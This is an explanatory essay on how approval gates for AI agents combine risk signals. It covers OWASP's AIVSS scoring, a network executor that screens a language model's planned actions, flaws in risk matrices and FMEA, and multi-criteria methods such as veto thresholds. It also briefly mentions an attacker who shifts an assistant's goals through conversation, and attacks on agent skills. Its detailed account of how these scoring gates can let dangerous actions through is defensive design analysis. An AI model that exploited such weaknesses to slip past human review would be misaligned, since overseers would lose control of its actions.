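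OWASP chose equal weights because it considered the flaw and the agent equally important, and because a simple average is easy to understand. It also required the two component scores to appear with the result. A person who sees 9.8 and 2.0 beside the 5.7 can spot the problem, but software that reads only the total will miss it.

Version 0.8, from March 2026, dropped the average. OWASP now starts with the technical severity and adds an uplift, which fills part of the gap between that severity and 10:

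uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of agent factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

For the same flaw, the gap is 0.2 and the uplift is 0.04, so the score before mitigation is 9.8. If both inputs are rescaled from 0 to 1, this step is the probabilistic sum that CVSS 3.1 uses to combine impacts. The result can't be lower than the technical severity, so a harmless agent no longer lowers a severe flaw's score.

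The new rule also corrects the opposite error. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker slowly changes the goals of an online assistant through conversation. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but its agent factors sum to 6.5. The new rule gives it a score of 7.1, which counts as high, while the old formula would have given 4.2.

The agent score can still dilute a severe factor, because the formula adds the ten factors and divides by ten. If an agent's only risky feature is full autonomy over a production system, that feature fills less than a tenth of the gap, and a flaw rated 2.1 rises to only 2.9, which is low.

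The mitigation factor has a larger effect. It is 1.0 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The flaw that scored 9.8 falls to 8.2 with partial mitigation and to 6.6 with strong. Scores are capped at 10 before this step, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which makes it medium at most. OWASP describes the technical severity as a floor, but the mitigation factor can lower the final score below it.

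A lower score is reasonable if the safeguards work. OWASP assumes weak mitigation unless the assessor can show otherwise, and it reserves the 0.67 multiplier for safeguards that have passed validation and work consistently in real use. It calls this value provisional until organizations report how well their safeguards perform. But the multiplication combines how bad the harm would be and how likely the safeguards are to prevent it into one score. In another OWASP example, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply, and the score is 9.2. Strong mitigation would reduce this to 6.1, which would no longer reflect how severe the harm would be if the safeguards failed.

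In version 0.8, OWASP recommends that a committee combine the scores with its own judgment before an agent is released, and that high-risk agents get a deeper review. It also warns against averaging scores across several flaws, because the scores rank flaws but don't measure how much worse one is than another. OWASP is developing decision trees to use alongside the scores.

### A mobile network where old data outweighs the action

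In Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, a language model plans changes to a mobile network, such as putting a radio cell to sleep to save energy. A separate program, the executor, decides whether to release each change, reject it or hold it for more evidence. Its risk score is

0.3 × action class + 0.3 × staleness + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × contention.

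The action class scores 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on how risky that type of change is. Staleness is the age of the planner's data as a share of the maximum allowed age. Conflict measures clashes with other pending changes, and contention measures how busy the affected equipment is. The executor can release a change without more evidence if its score is at most 0.30 for energy-saving changes, or 0.25 for changes that protect promised service levels.

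An action in the highest class, such as reconfiguring a radio, scores 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, when the data is fresh, there is no conflict and the equipment is idle. That is below both thresholds, although the authors list reconfiguring a radio as hard to reverse. An action in the lowest class, such as waking a cell, scores only 0.06 for its class. But if the data is just inside the age limit, staleness adds 0.30, and the total of 0.36 is above both thresholds. On this score alone, the riskier change could go ahead while the safer one is delayed.

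Moving an action from the lowest class to the highest adds only 0.18 to the score. In the energy-saving case, where the age limit is 30 seconds, data that is 18 seconds older adds as much. The score therefore depends more on the quality of the executor's information than on the harm the action could do. It helps a little that equipment is rarely idle, because the energy-saving threshold stops a top-class action once the equipment is more than 30% busy, even if the data is perfectly fresh. Liu and colleagues set the weights and thresholds by hand as defaults that an operator can understand.

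The executor also runs checks besides the score. Before calculating the score, it rejects any change that has expired, uses data that is too old, or is reversible but comes without a valid way to undo it. Later it compares its score with the planner's own estimate and holds the change if they differ by more than 0.15. For example, the executor scored the radio change at 0.24, so it would hold the change if the planner had rated it at 0.5.

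The strongest protection is a separate feasibility check. A statistical model estimates the chance that a change is unsafe. The check also uses simulated cases, grouped by action class and estimated risk. Each group gets a cautious upper limit on the rate of unsafe changes, and this limit never falls as the estimated risk rises. The executor can release a change only if the limit is within the risk budget for its class. The base budgets are 0.20 for the lowest class, 0.10 for the middle and 0.05 for the highest.

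A top-class change that scores 0.24 must therefore also meet a limit four times stricter than the lowest class's, and no amount of fresh data can offset a failure to meet it. In a variant of the executor that works with a limited supply of evidence, Liu and colleagues dropped the weighted score and kept this check, which allowed low- and medium-class changes and refused high-class ones.

That evidence comes from simulation, so the accuracy of the limits depends on the accuracy of the simulated outcomes. In separate test cases, 16% of one group of changes were unsafe, above the group's limit of about 13%. The group had 100 cases, and chance could explain the difference.

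### One maximum rating against the threshold

The table shows how much one factor at its maximum can contribute to each score when the other factors are zero. For both versions of AIVSS, that factor is technical severity.

| Score | Most that one factor can contribute | Score that changes the outcome | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AURA*, five equal dimensions | 20 | 30, no automatic approval | Variance and optional rules |
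| Skill Agentic Risk Score | 2.2 | 4.0, suspicious | Separate ratings and the model's verdict |
| AIVSS 0.5, default multiplier | 4.85 | 7.0, high | Component scores |
| AIVSS 0.8, weak mitigation | 10 | 7.0, high | Committee review |
| AIVSS 0.8, strong mitigation | 6.7 | 7.0, high | Committee review |
| Network executor, action class | 0.24 | Above 0.25 or 0.30, held | Required risk limit for each class |

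In every row except AIVSS 0.8 with weak mitigation, the severe factor can't change the outcome by itself, because its weight or multiplier keeps even the highest rating below the threshold. This is dangerous when nothing outside the total can override the result. The network executor requires its separate check to pass before every release. *AURA* provides a way to do the same, but a user who adopts only its formula and sample bands would approve the action that scored 28.

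## What goes wrong when ratings are multiplied or placed in a risk matrix?

A rating such as "high privacy risk", which the formulas above take as given, often combines judgments of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Many organizations combine these judgments with a risk matrix, a grid whose rows are categories of likelihood and whose columns are categories of severity. An assessor picks a row and a column, and the color of the cell where they cross sets the priority: green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to watch or reduce, and red for risks that someone must deal with. If the matrix puts a dangerous action in a green cell, the gate starts from a low privacy rating, and neither averaging the ratings nor taking their maximum can correct it.

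### From a loss to a color

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a 2013 paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes how companies usually build and use a risk matrix. A company chooses the size of the grid, most often five by five, and the number of colors. Its staff list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and loss of each outcome, place each one in a cell, and rank them by score. In one such matrix, a probability of 10% to 20% is "seldom" and scores 4, while any loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss of $50 billion, on the scale of what the Macondo blowout cost BP, therefore gets the same score as a loss of $21 million.

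Risk here means the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a good matrix should rank outcomes by that product. Most critics apply this test, although it leaves out how strongly the people in charge want to avoid a disaster. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that the colors mean nothing unless the decision-maker has chosen them, because likelihood and loss alone don't determine which risks are acceptable. For an approval gate, the decision-maker is whoever is accountable for the agent's actions, who may not be the person who wrote the checker.

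### Why even a well-made matrix gets some risks backwards

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. Some of the other pairs share a color, so the matrix can't rank them even when one hazard is far larger, a problem Cox calls range compression. Others have neighboring colors, and the hazard with the milder color may be the larger risk.

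*Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains these reversals geometrically. All combinations of probability and loss with the same product lie on a curve that slopes down across the grid, because a larger loss needs a smaller probability to give the same result. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Some cells therefore contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbors do.

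Since a perfect ranking is impossible, Cox set three weaker conditions. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one. A small rise in likelihood and severity must not take a risk from green to red without passing through yellow. Risks of equal size should have the same color, at least for red and green. For a three-by-three grid with three colors, only one coloring meets all three conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right corner is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

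Even this matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a firm divides probability and losses from $0 to $90,000 into three equal bands each. An action with a 30% chance of losing $80,000 has high severity but low likelihood, so it falls in the bottom row and is green. Another with a 35% chance of losing $35,000 falls in the middle cell and is yellow. The expected loss, probability times size, is $24,000 for the green action and $12,250 for the yellow one. A gate that runs green actions and escalates yellow ones would escalate only the action with the smaller expected loss.

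Every risk in the red cell has a higher expected loss than any risk in a green cell, since the smallest expected loss in red is $40,000 and the largest in green is $30,000. But this gate's threshold is the border between green and yellow, where Cox's conditions don't guarantee that order.

### When severe harms are rare

Cox shows that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a two-by-two grid. A hazard is low risk if both frequency and severity are low, high risk if both are high, and medium risk if only one is high. Cox assumes that frequency equals a constant minus severity.

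Suppose each hazard's severity and frequency add up to 0.75, and the border between low and high is 0.5. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so the grid rates it low, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05, so the grid rates it medium, but its risk is 0.035. Every low-rated hazard has a risk of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated one has a risk below that. Someone who used the grid to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would therefore be wrong every time, while choosing at random would be right half the time.

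Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation to be common, because risk managers have already worked to make the most serious hazards rare. The same could be true of an agent whose developers have fixed the severe failures that used to happen often.

The researchers tested the idea on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Range compression was clear, since the largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. But the low and medium infections were in the right order. The reversal appeared only after they generated four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium, with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an observed risk of 3 was rated low.

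Cox's line is thus an extreme case, and a negative correlation doesn't by itself make a matrix worse than chance. Vatanpour and colleagues advise assessors to check whether severe harms are also rare, and to use a matrix to inform a decision but not to determine it.

### Thirty papers from the oil industry

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel studied how petroleum engineers use risk matrices. They searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's papers, for papers published since 2000 that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. After dropping papers that repeated the same example, they had 30. Most of these papers colored the cells inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones. Because the sample contains only papers that recommend matrices, it can't show how common such mistakes are across the industry.

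In 25 of the 30 papers a higher score means a worse risk, and in the other five a lower score does. This choice can change the ranking when the scores are multiplied. Suppose a moderate risk scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, while a very unlikely but catastrophic risk scores 1 and 5. If higher scores are worse, the products are 9 and 5, so the moderate risk ranks first. Reversing both scales changes the catastrophic risk's scores to 5 and 1 and leaves the moderate risk's scores at 3 and 3. The products are still 9 and 5, but the lower number is now worse, so the catastrophic risk ranks first.

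A score of 1 lowers the product, which makes a risk look small when 1 means "very unlikely" on an ascending scale but urgent when 1 means "catastrophic" on a descending scale, where lower products rank as more urgent. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example that Bratvold presented, in which ascending scores ranked "severe losses" ahead of preventing a blowout, and reversing the scale changed the order.

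The width of the categories also affects the ranking. Thomas and his co-authors varied a multiplier that sets where each category begins and ends, and the ranking changed except when the consequence scores were ascending. A small shift in a boundary could change the priorities substantially.

### Labels that only give an order

The deeper problem is that the scores in a matrix usually come from an ordinal scale, which gives the order of values but not the distances between them. Places in a race, for example, show who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. Adding and subtracting require a scale with known distances, such as temperature, and ratios also require a true zero, which weight has. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, traces these distinctions to S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of scales.

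Suppose the checkers in the accounting example rate two actions on five levels: very low, low, medium, high and critical. They rate action A, the email with customers' payment records, as critical for privacy and very low for financial and operational harm. They rate action B, the change to the billing system, as medium on all three. The gate must convert these levels to numbers before it can average them, and both sets of numbers below keep the levels in order.

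| Labels for the five levels | Average of A | Average of B | Maximum of A | Maximum of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

B has the higher average under the first set of labels and A has the higher average under the second, although neither action has changed. In the first set, the step from high to critical is as large as the step from very low to low, while in the second it is eight times as large. If the checkers supplied only words, their ratings give no reason to prefer either set. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores for the same reason.

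Multiplying has the same flaw. A Wolters Kluwer article on aviation safety describes an example matrix from Britain's aviation regulator whose numbers imply that one combination of likelihood and severity is exactly twice as risky as another, which ordinal ratings can't establish. The practice persists in *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* (2026), which chose the matrix method because its survey data were ordinal but describes multiplying the ratings to get a score.

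Adding likelihood and severity scores can rank risks differently from multiplying them. Scores of 1 and 5 have a sum of 6 and a product of 5, while scores of 2 and 3 have a sum of 5 and a product of 6, so the first risk ranks higher under addition and the second under multiplication. This contradicts Talbot (2017), who adds the scores in *What's right with risk matrices?* and says that multiplying them would give the same priorities.

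If each step on both scales stands for a fivefold increase, the first risk is 1 × 625, or 625, and the second is 5 × 25, or 125. Adding the scores therefore puts the two risks in the right order, while multiplying them reverses it. Adding works because raising either score by one level always multiplies the risk by five. Arithmetic on scores can thus be sound, but only after someone has established how large an increase each step represents, and a scale with known steps is no longer merely ordinal.

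Taking the maximum doesn't require that information. In the table, A has the higher maximum under both sets of labels, and it would under any other set that keeps the same order and is used for every signal. A threshold of "high or above" also keeps its meaning, whatever number stands for "high."

But taking the maximum still means comparing one signal with another. Suppose a firm's privacy team calls any leaked name a high risk, while its finance team reserves "high" for losses above $1 million. A gate that escalates at "high" would then stop an email that mentions one customer and let a $900,000 payment through as medium. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment that lists the difficulty of comparing different kinds of consequence as a limitation of matrices. The standard also states that no set number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one, which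 counts against adding ratings too.

Separate limits for each signal would solve the firm's problem, for example by escalating privacy risks from "critical" and financial risks from "medium."

Language models that act as checkers may also use the scales differently. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) had five models each list ten risks of using AI in lung medicine and rate them from 1 to 5. The average impact rating ranged from 3.50 for Claude to 4.40 for ChatGPT. Each model rated its own list, so the gap may reflect different risks as much as different standards. A team could separate the two by giving every model the same actions to rate.

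### How carmakers stopped multiplying

Engineers ran into the same problem with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which they use to list the ways a product or process can fail and decide which to fix first. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection (how likely checks are to miss it). Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

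Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two failures that both score 120 when their severity, occurrence and detection ratings are multiplied. The first is rated 10, 6 and 2, so it threatens someone's life but inspectors would almost always catch it. The second is rated 2, 6 and 10, so nobody would catch it but customers would hardly notice it.

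Krisper objects that the severity scale mixes four kinds of effect: annoyance, the loss of a secondary function, the loss of a main function, and danger to people. He also points out that better detection lowers the number without making the hazard less severe. In a factory, finding a cracked part before it ships prevents harm, but detecting an agent's mistake helps only if the detection comes before the effect. For example, a log of every payment to a stranger makes a mistaken payment easy to find but doesn't recover the money.

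The car industry had known about this weakness for years, and a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States, AIAG (2008), suggested that companies should not use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk. According to Quality Digest (2020), earlier practice also required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings. This rule was in effect a veto, meaning that one signal could force a review regardless of the others.

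In 2019 the American group and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook. Both AIAG (2019) and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) say its main change to risk ratings was replacing the risk priority number with an action priority. A team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low, with most weight on severity, then occurrence, then detection. The first of Barsalou's two failures is high and the second is low. When the priority is high, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are enough. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another standard for the method, also introduced action priority, and Barsalou notes that it lets companies use either action priority or the risk priority number.

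The table avoids the ordinal problem because it uses only the order of the ratings, so assigning new numbers to the same ten levels would not change any entry. The score table in CVSS 4.0 works similarly.

However, a high severity rating does not guarantee a high priority in the table. In the version Barsalou prints, a failure with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection rating of 4 gets a low priority, although its product is also 120. So does any failure with an occurrence of 1, even one that could kill someone. The older rule would have required attention to both. A team that wants severity alone to force a review has to build that into the table or keep a separate rule.

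Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations in which every rating was equally common. The table rated 3,199 of them high priority, while 5,141 had a risk priority number of at least 100. Acting only on high priorities would therefore take much less work than acting on every combination that reached 100, but acting on high and medium priorities would take about the same amount. The two methods also selected different combinations, since 249 of the high-priority ones had a risk priority number below 100 and 625 of the low-priority ones had one of 100 or more. Ratings in a real factory are not spread so evenly, and Barsalou chose the cutoff of 100 only to make the comparison possible.

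Lookup tables get harder to write as the number of signals grows. Barsalou's compact version covers three ratings in 75 cells. A gate with ten signals, each with five levels, would have nearly ten million combinations, so its designers would have to group the signals or write general rules.

### Discussion, reading and real units

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but replies that most of them matter only when people use a matrix in isolation. A matrix helps people in a workshop stay on topic, notice the largest risks and argue about them, which can be more useful than the rating itself. A matrix works only if the risks and categories are clear. "Compromise of sensitive information" is too vague to rate because it could mean a hacker's attack or an employee posting the wrong file, which differ in likelihood and remedy. Talbot wants each risk to name the consequence, the asset, the source and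 the event.

In one of Talbot's examples, staff might slip on water from a leaking pipe. The assessors first call an injury unlikely, then check the records, find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years, and raise the likelihood. They also raise the consequence, because an internal committee would look into the accident, and he bases the overall rating on the more serious of the possible consequences.

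This defense applies when a team meets to decide which tools should need approval, but not when a gate lets an action run because its cell is green, since nobody discusses that action or checks the records. Talbot himself describes the matrix as a way to support decisions, not a tool for making them.

Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) later tested the narrower question of whether people can read them. In two online experiments, 2,699 people in Britain answered questions about flood risks. In the first, some saw a standard matrix and others read a short text with the same information. On 18 questions that required comparing risks, the matrix group averaged 7.6 right answers and the text group 7.2, a difference that chance could explain.

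In the second experiment, each step on the scales stood for a fivefold increase, and all participants were told this. Those who saw levels labeled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4 right answers, compared with 7.6 for those who saw levels labeled 1 to 5. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer just by reading the 1-to-625 labels. With other changes to the design, including cells that grow with the risk, the score reached about 11 out of 18, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that ran the study.

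A gate that shows ratings to a reviewer could use such labels where the steps have known sizes. But participants in the experiments were given the ratings, so the results can't show whether assessors put real risks in the right cells. Even with the best design, people got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices and would drop them altogether. He proposes that assessors instead estimate each input as a range or a probability distribution in real units. A computer then simulates many possible outcomes, and the organization compares the results with the losses it has decided to tolerate, such as the largest loss it would accept at a probability of 10%.

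One of Krisper's examples shows how turning known figures into categories can lose the information needed to rank two risks correctly. A car leaks half a liter of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. On a four-level scale, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, while the plane scores 4 and 1. The products are 6 and 4, so the car looks worse. But the plane leaks 200 liters a year and the car only 26 (Krisper gives about 100 for the car, but half a liter a week comes to 26).

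Talbot gives the usual reply that good data are often lacking. Ranges can help. Suppose the accounting agent's spreadsheet covers 4,000 customers, a leak would cost between $5 and $50 per customer, and the chance that the address is wrong is between 2% and 10%. The expected loss is then between $400 and $20,000. If the firm's limit is $5,000, the gate can escalate the email because the range extends past the limit. A single "medium" rating would have hidden the uncertainty in the estimate.

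Krisper concedes that a quantified method can also leave out an important factor, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether an estimate was right. He argues from examples and doesn't test whether quantified methods lead to better decisions. O'Reilly's *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, a chapter from a book on cybersecurity, says there is evidence of measurable improvement and offers a simple method that replaces each part of a matrix with a quantity.

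For a gate that acts without discussion, Krisper has the better case where harm can be counted in units such as dollars, customer records or minutes of downtime. Some harms, such as the exposure of a person's medical history, have no obvious unit, and a dollar figure for them may be as arbitrary as a score from 1 to 5. For those harms, a gate can keep ratings in words and use only their order, either by setting a limit for each signal or by using a lookup table.

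## When may a low risk on one count make up for a high risk on another?

A firm that wants auditors to check its payment records has to accept some privacy risk, and it may accept more if doing so avoids a large financial loss. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the study of such choices. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, describes it as a way to choose rationally between options when objectives conflict. A criterion is a count on which people judge the options, so a risk signal is an action's rating on one criterion.

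An aggregation rule is compensatory if a low risk on one criterion can offset a high risk on another, as in an average, and non-compensatory if some high risks cannot be offset. Compensatory rules are the usual choice in some fields. Gan, Fernandez and colleagues reviewed 96 sustainability indices in *When to use what* and found that 86% add up their indicators.

### A weight is an exchange rate

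Suppose a gate uses a weighted average with weights of 0.5 for privacy, 0.3 for financial harm and 0.2 for operational harm. A change of plan that raises the privacy signal by 0.10 raises the score by 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05. To cancel this, the financial signal has to fall by 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.17. In general,

required fall in financial signal = rise in privacy signal × (privacy weight ÷ financial weight).

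Suppose the privacy signal rises in a straight line from 0 for no exposed customer records to 1 for 10,000, and the financial signal from 0 for no loss to 1 for a loss of $30,000. The change of plan then exposes 1,000 more records and has to reduce the loss by $5,000 to leave the score unchanged, so each exposed record counts as much in the score as $5 of loss.

Now suppose the finance team changes its scale so that 1 stands for $300,000, while the weights stay the same. The same fall of 0.17 is now worth $50,000, so each record counts for $50. The firm now values each record's privacy at ten times the earlier amount, although nobody decided that it should.

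Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, calls weights "exchange rates" for this reason. He argues that asking how important one criterion is relative to another, such as saving money relative to saving lives, is meaningless, even though people can answer. A more useful question is how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for doing less well on another.

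The Government Analysis Function describes a typical mistake, which is to give safety a very high weight because it sounds important, although the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Its guide recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the improvements from worst to best on each criterion. In Morton's version, a buyer imagines owning a house that is the worst on every criterion, and a fairy godmother offers to improve one criterion at a time. The criterion the buyer improves first gets the highest weight, the second gets the next highest, and so on.

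A related method finds a weight by looking for a point of indifference. Morton compares a small home at £120,000 with a larger one at £220,000. The buyer prefers the small home, so the analyst raises its price until the buyer has no preference between the two, which happens at £180,000. On the buyer's own scale of value, £180,000 is halfway between the worst price and the best, so going from the small size to the larger one is worth half as much as cutting the price from £220,000 to £120,000.

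The person accountable for an agent can answer the same kind of question. If they would accept exposing 1,000 more records only to avoid a $20,000 loss, the value of privacy implied by the original weights is a quarter of what they think it is worth. Equal weights have the same problem, since they treat the full range of one scale as worth the full range of another. Nearly half of the indices that Gan and colleagues reviewed use equal weights.

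### Risks that depend on each other

With fixed weights, a privacy risk counts the same whatever else is true of the action. This requires mutual preferential independence, a condition set out in Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. The Government Analysis Function defines it as requiring that the trade-off between any two criteria not depend on the level of a third. A common warning sign that the condition doesn't hold is that someone can't state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion.

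The condition fails when sensitive data might go to an untrusted recipient. For example, the accounting agent could send an outside office the full payment records, or spend $200 to prepare a copy without names. The firm would rather send the full records if the office is its long-standing auditor, but would rather pay for the copy if the recipient is unknown. No weighted sum of data sensitivity, recipient and cost can represent both preferences, because an unknown recipient adds the same number of points to both plans and so can't change which one scores lower.

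Yes-or-no signals can have the same problem. Imagine a gate with four of them: sensitive data, an unknown recipient, a large payment and a new payee. Each is mild alone. The firm wants a person to review two kinds of action:

- sensitive data going to an unknown recipient
- a large payment going to a new payee

The firm wants two other actions to run without approval. One is the payroll, which combines sensitive data with a large payment but goes only to people the firm knows. The other sends a public price list and a $20 deposit to a new market stall, which is both an unknown recipient and a new payee.

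No choice of weights and threshold can produce these four decisions. The two dangerous actions together contain each signal once, as do the two harmless ones, so both pairs have the same total score. That total would have to be at least twice the threshold for the dangerous pair and less than twice the threshold for the harmless pair. A worst-case rule also fails, because the highest signal is mild for all four actions.

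One remedy is to redefine the criteria. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares little about having both. Replacing the two criteria with one for exercise facilities solves the problem. A gate could likewise use a single disclosure signal from a checker that looks at the data and the recipient together.

Another remedy is to multiply the risks instead of adding them. Health economists value a treatment by multiplying the years of life it adds by a factor for the quality of those years. If they added the two numbers, zero years of perfect health would still count as a benefit. The expected harm of a disclosure could be calculated the same way, as the damage from misuse multiplied by the chance that the recipient misuses the data, provided that both are real quantities and not ratings from 1 to 5.

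The Choquet integral builds the interaction into the aggregation rule by giving a weight to every set of signals as well as to each signal alone. In the example, a designer could give 0.125 to each single signal, 0.25 to most pairs and 0.5 to the two dangerous pairs. If each signal is either present or absent, the score is the weight of the set of signals present. With a threshold of 0.4, the two dangerous actions go to a person and the other two run.

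For graded signals, the integral starts at zero and multiplies each rise to the next-highest signal by the weight of the set of signals that reach that level, then adds the results. If data sensitivity is 0.9, the unknown recipient is 0.6 and the other two signals are zero, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.125, or about 0.34. The method needs many weights, because each set of signals has its own. Ten signals require 1,023 weights, and even a version that models only single signals and pairs requires 55.

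Independence can justify using a sum to rank actions, but not treating equal differences in score as equal differences in how strongly people feel. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* covers what the second use requires, and *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published work cites independence without mentioning that requirement. A gate that only compares scores with a threshold needs only the ranking.

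### Three rules that restrict trade-offs

Suppose the agent can send the payment records to the auditor in three ways. A new encrypted transfer service protects the records well, but it commits the firm to an expensive contract and changes live systems. The auditor's upload page protects them almost as well. Email is cheap and simple but exposes them. The risk signals in this example are invented.

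| Plan | Privacy | Financial | Operational | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer service | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Upload page | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Email | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

**Conjunctive limits** require a plan to be acceptable on every criterion. With a limit of 0.5 on each signal, the upload page passes, while the transfer service fails on two counts and email on one. This is the rule from the earlier comparison of formulas that gave each signal its own limit. It doesn't rank the plans that pass, and a small difference near a limit can change the result. A plan with 0.49 on all three signals passes, while one with 0.51 for privacy and zero on the other two fails.

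**Lexicographic order** compares plans on the most important criterion and moves to the next only to break a tie. If privacy comes first, the transfer service ranks above the upload page because its privacy risk is 0.20 rather than 0.21, even though its financial and operational risks are much higher. A difference that small could easily be noise in a model's rating.

Thresholds can reduce this problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a self-driving system with a lexicographic order over lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort, each with its own threshold. If a firm decides that any privacy signal below 0.30 is good enough, the transfer service and the upload page tie on privacy, and the upload page is preferred because its financial risk is lower.

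**The veto threshold** comes from ELECTRE, a family of methods that dates from the 1960s and tests whether one option is at least as good as another. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) lists among the methods' main features that a gain on one criterion does not systematically compensate for a loss on another. A gate has to classify single actions, a task known in MCDA as sorting. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) explains that sorting methods compare each option with a fixed profile or norm, independently of the other options.

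Suppose the profile is 0.5 on every signal, and a plan may run if it is at least as safe as the profile. The concordance test adds the weights of the signals on which the plan is no worse than the profile. With equal weights and a required total of 0.6, the plan must be no worse on at least two of the three signals. Email passes because its financial and operational risks are low.

The discordance test then defeats the claim if the difference on any criterion is above the veto threshold, regardless of the concordance result (*Preference Incorporation into Many-Objective Optimization*, 2021). The privacy signal for email is 0.30 above the profile, so a veto threshold of 0.25 sends the plan to a person. If the signal were 0.60, it would be only 0.10 above the profile and the plan would run, although a conjunctive limit of 0.5 would have stopped it.

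ELECTRE III has a gradual version. Each criterion has a discordance d, which rises from 0 to 1 as the excess approaches the veto threshold. If no d is greater than the concordance c, the credibility of the claim is simply c. Otherwise, as *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) sets out, the credibility is

c × ∏ (1 − d) ÷ (1 − c),

where the product covers every criterion whose d is greater than c. Suppose d starts to rise at an excess of 0.10 and reaches 1 at 0.25. A version of the email plan with a privacy signal of 0.72 has an excess of 0.22 and a discordance of 0.8. Its concordance is two thirds, so its credibility is about 0.4. If the gate requires 0.6, a person reviews the plan even though its excess is below the veto threshold.

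Weights work as votes in the concordance test, so a plan earns the whole financial weight whether it beats the profile by 0.01 or by 0.45. Ersek Uyanık warns that the same weights mean different things in different models, so asking people how important each criterion is gives unreliable answers. She recommends asking them to classify concrete cases instead, and her algorithms use the answers to find which groups of criteria are enough for an option to pass. An agent's owner would see sample actions and say which may run. She reports that the main obstacle is the number and difficulty of the questions.

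### Sums that never trade

A weighted sum can enforce a strict order of priority if its weights are far enough apart. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses such a sum for cars whose rules are strictly ordered, such as avoiding a collision before keeping off the shoulder. Obeying a rule earns more points than obeying all the lower rules together. With three rules and the paper's multiplier of 2.01, the rewards are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so a path that obeys only the top rule beats one that obeys only the other two. A smaller term ranks paths that obey the same rules.

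Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDRE*, a study of attacks on agent skills, rank versions of a skill by the number of high, medium and low findings from a security scanner:

score = 10,000 × high + 1,000 × medium + 10 × low.

In 804 valid scans, no version had more than nine medium findings or more than five low ones. Those add up to at most 9,050 points, which is less than one high finding. Five low findings are worth 50 points, less than one medium finding. Within these limits, ranking by the sum gives exactly the same order as comparing high findings first, then medium, then low. (The main text of the paper prints the last weight as 100, which also meets the condition.)

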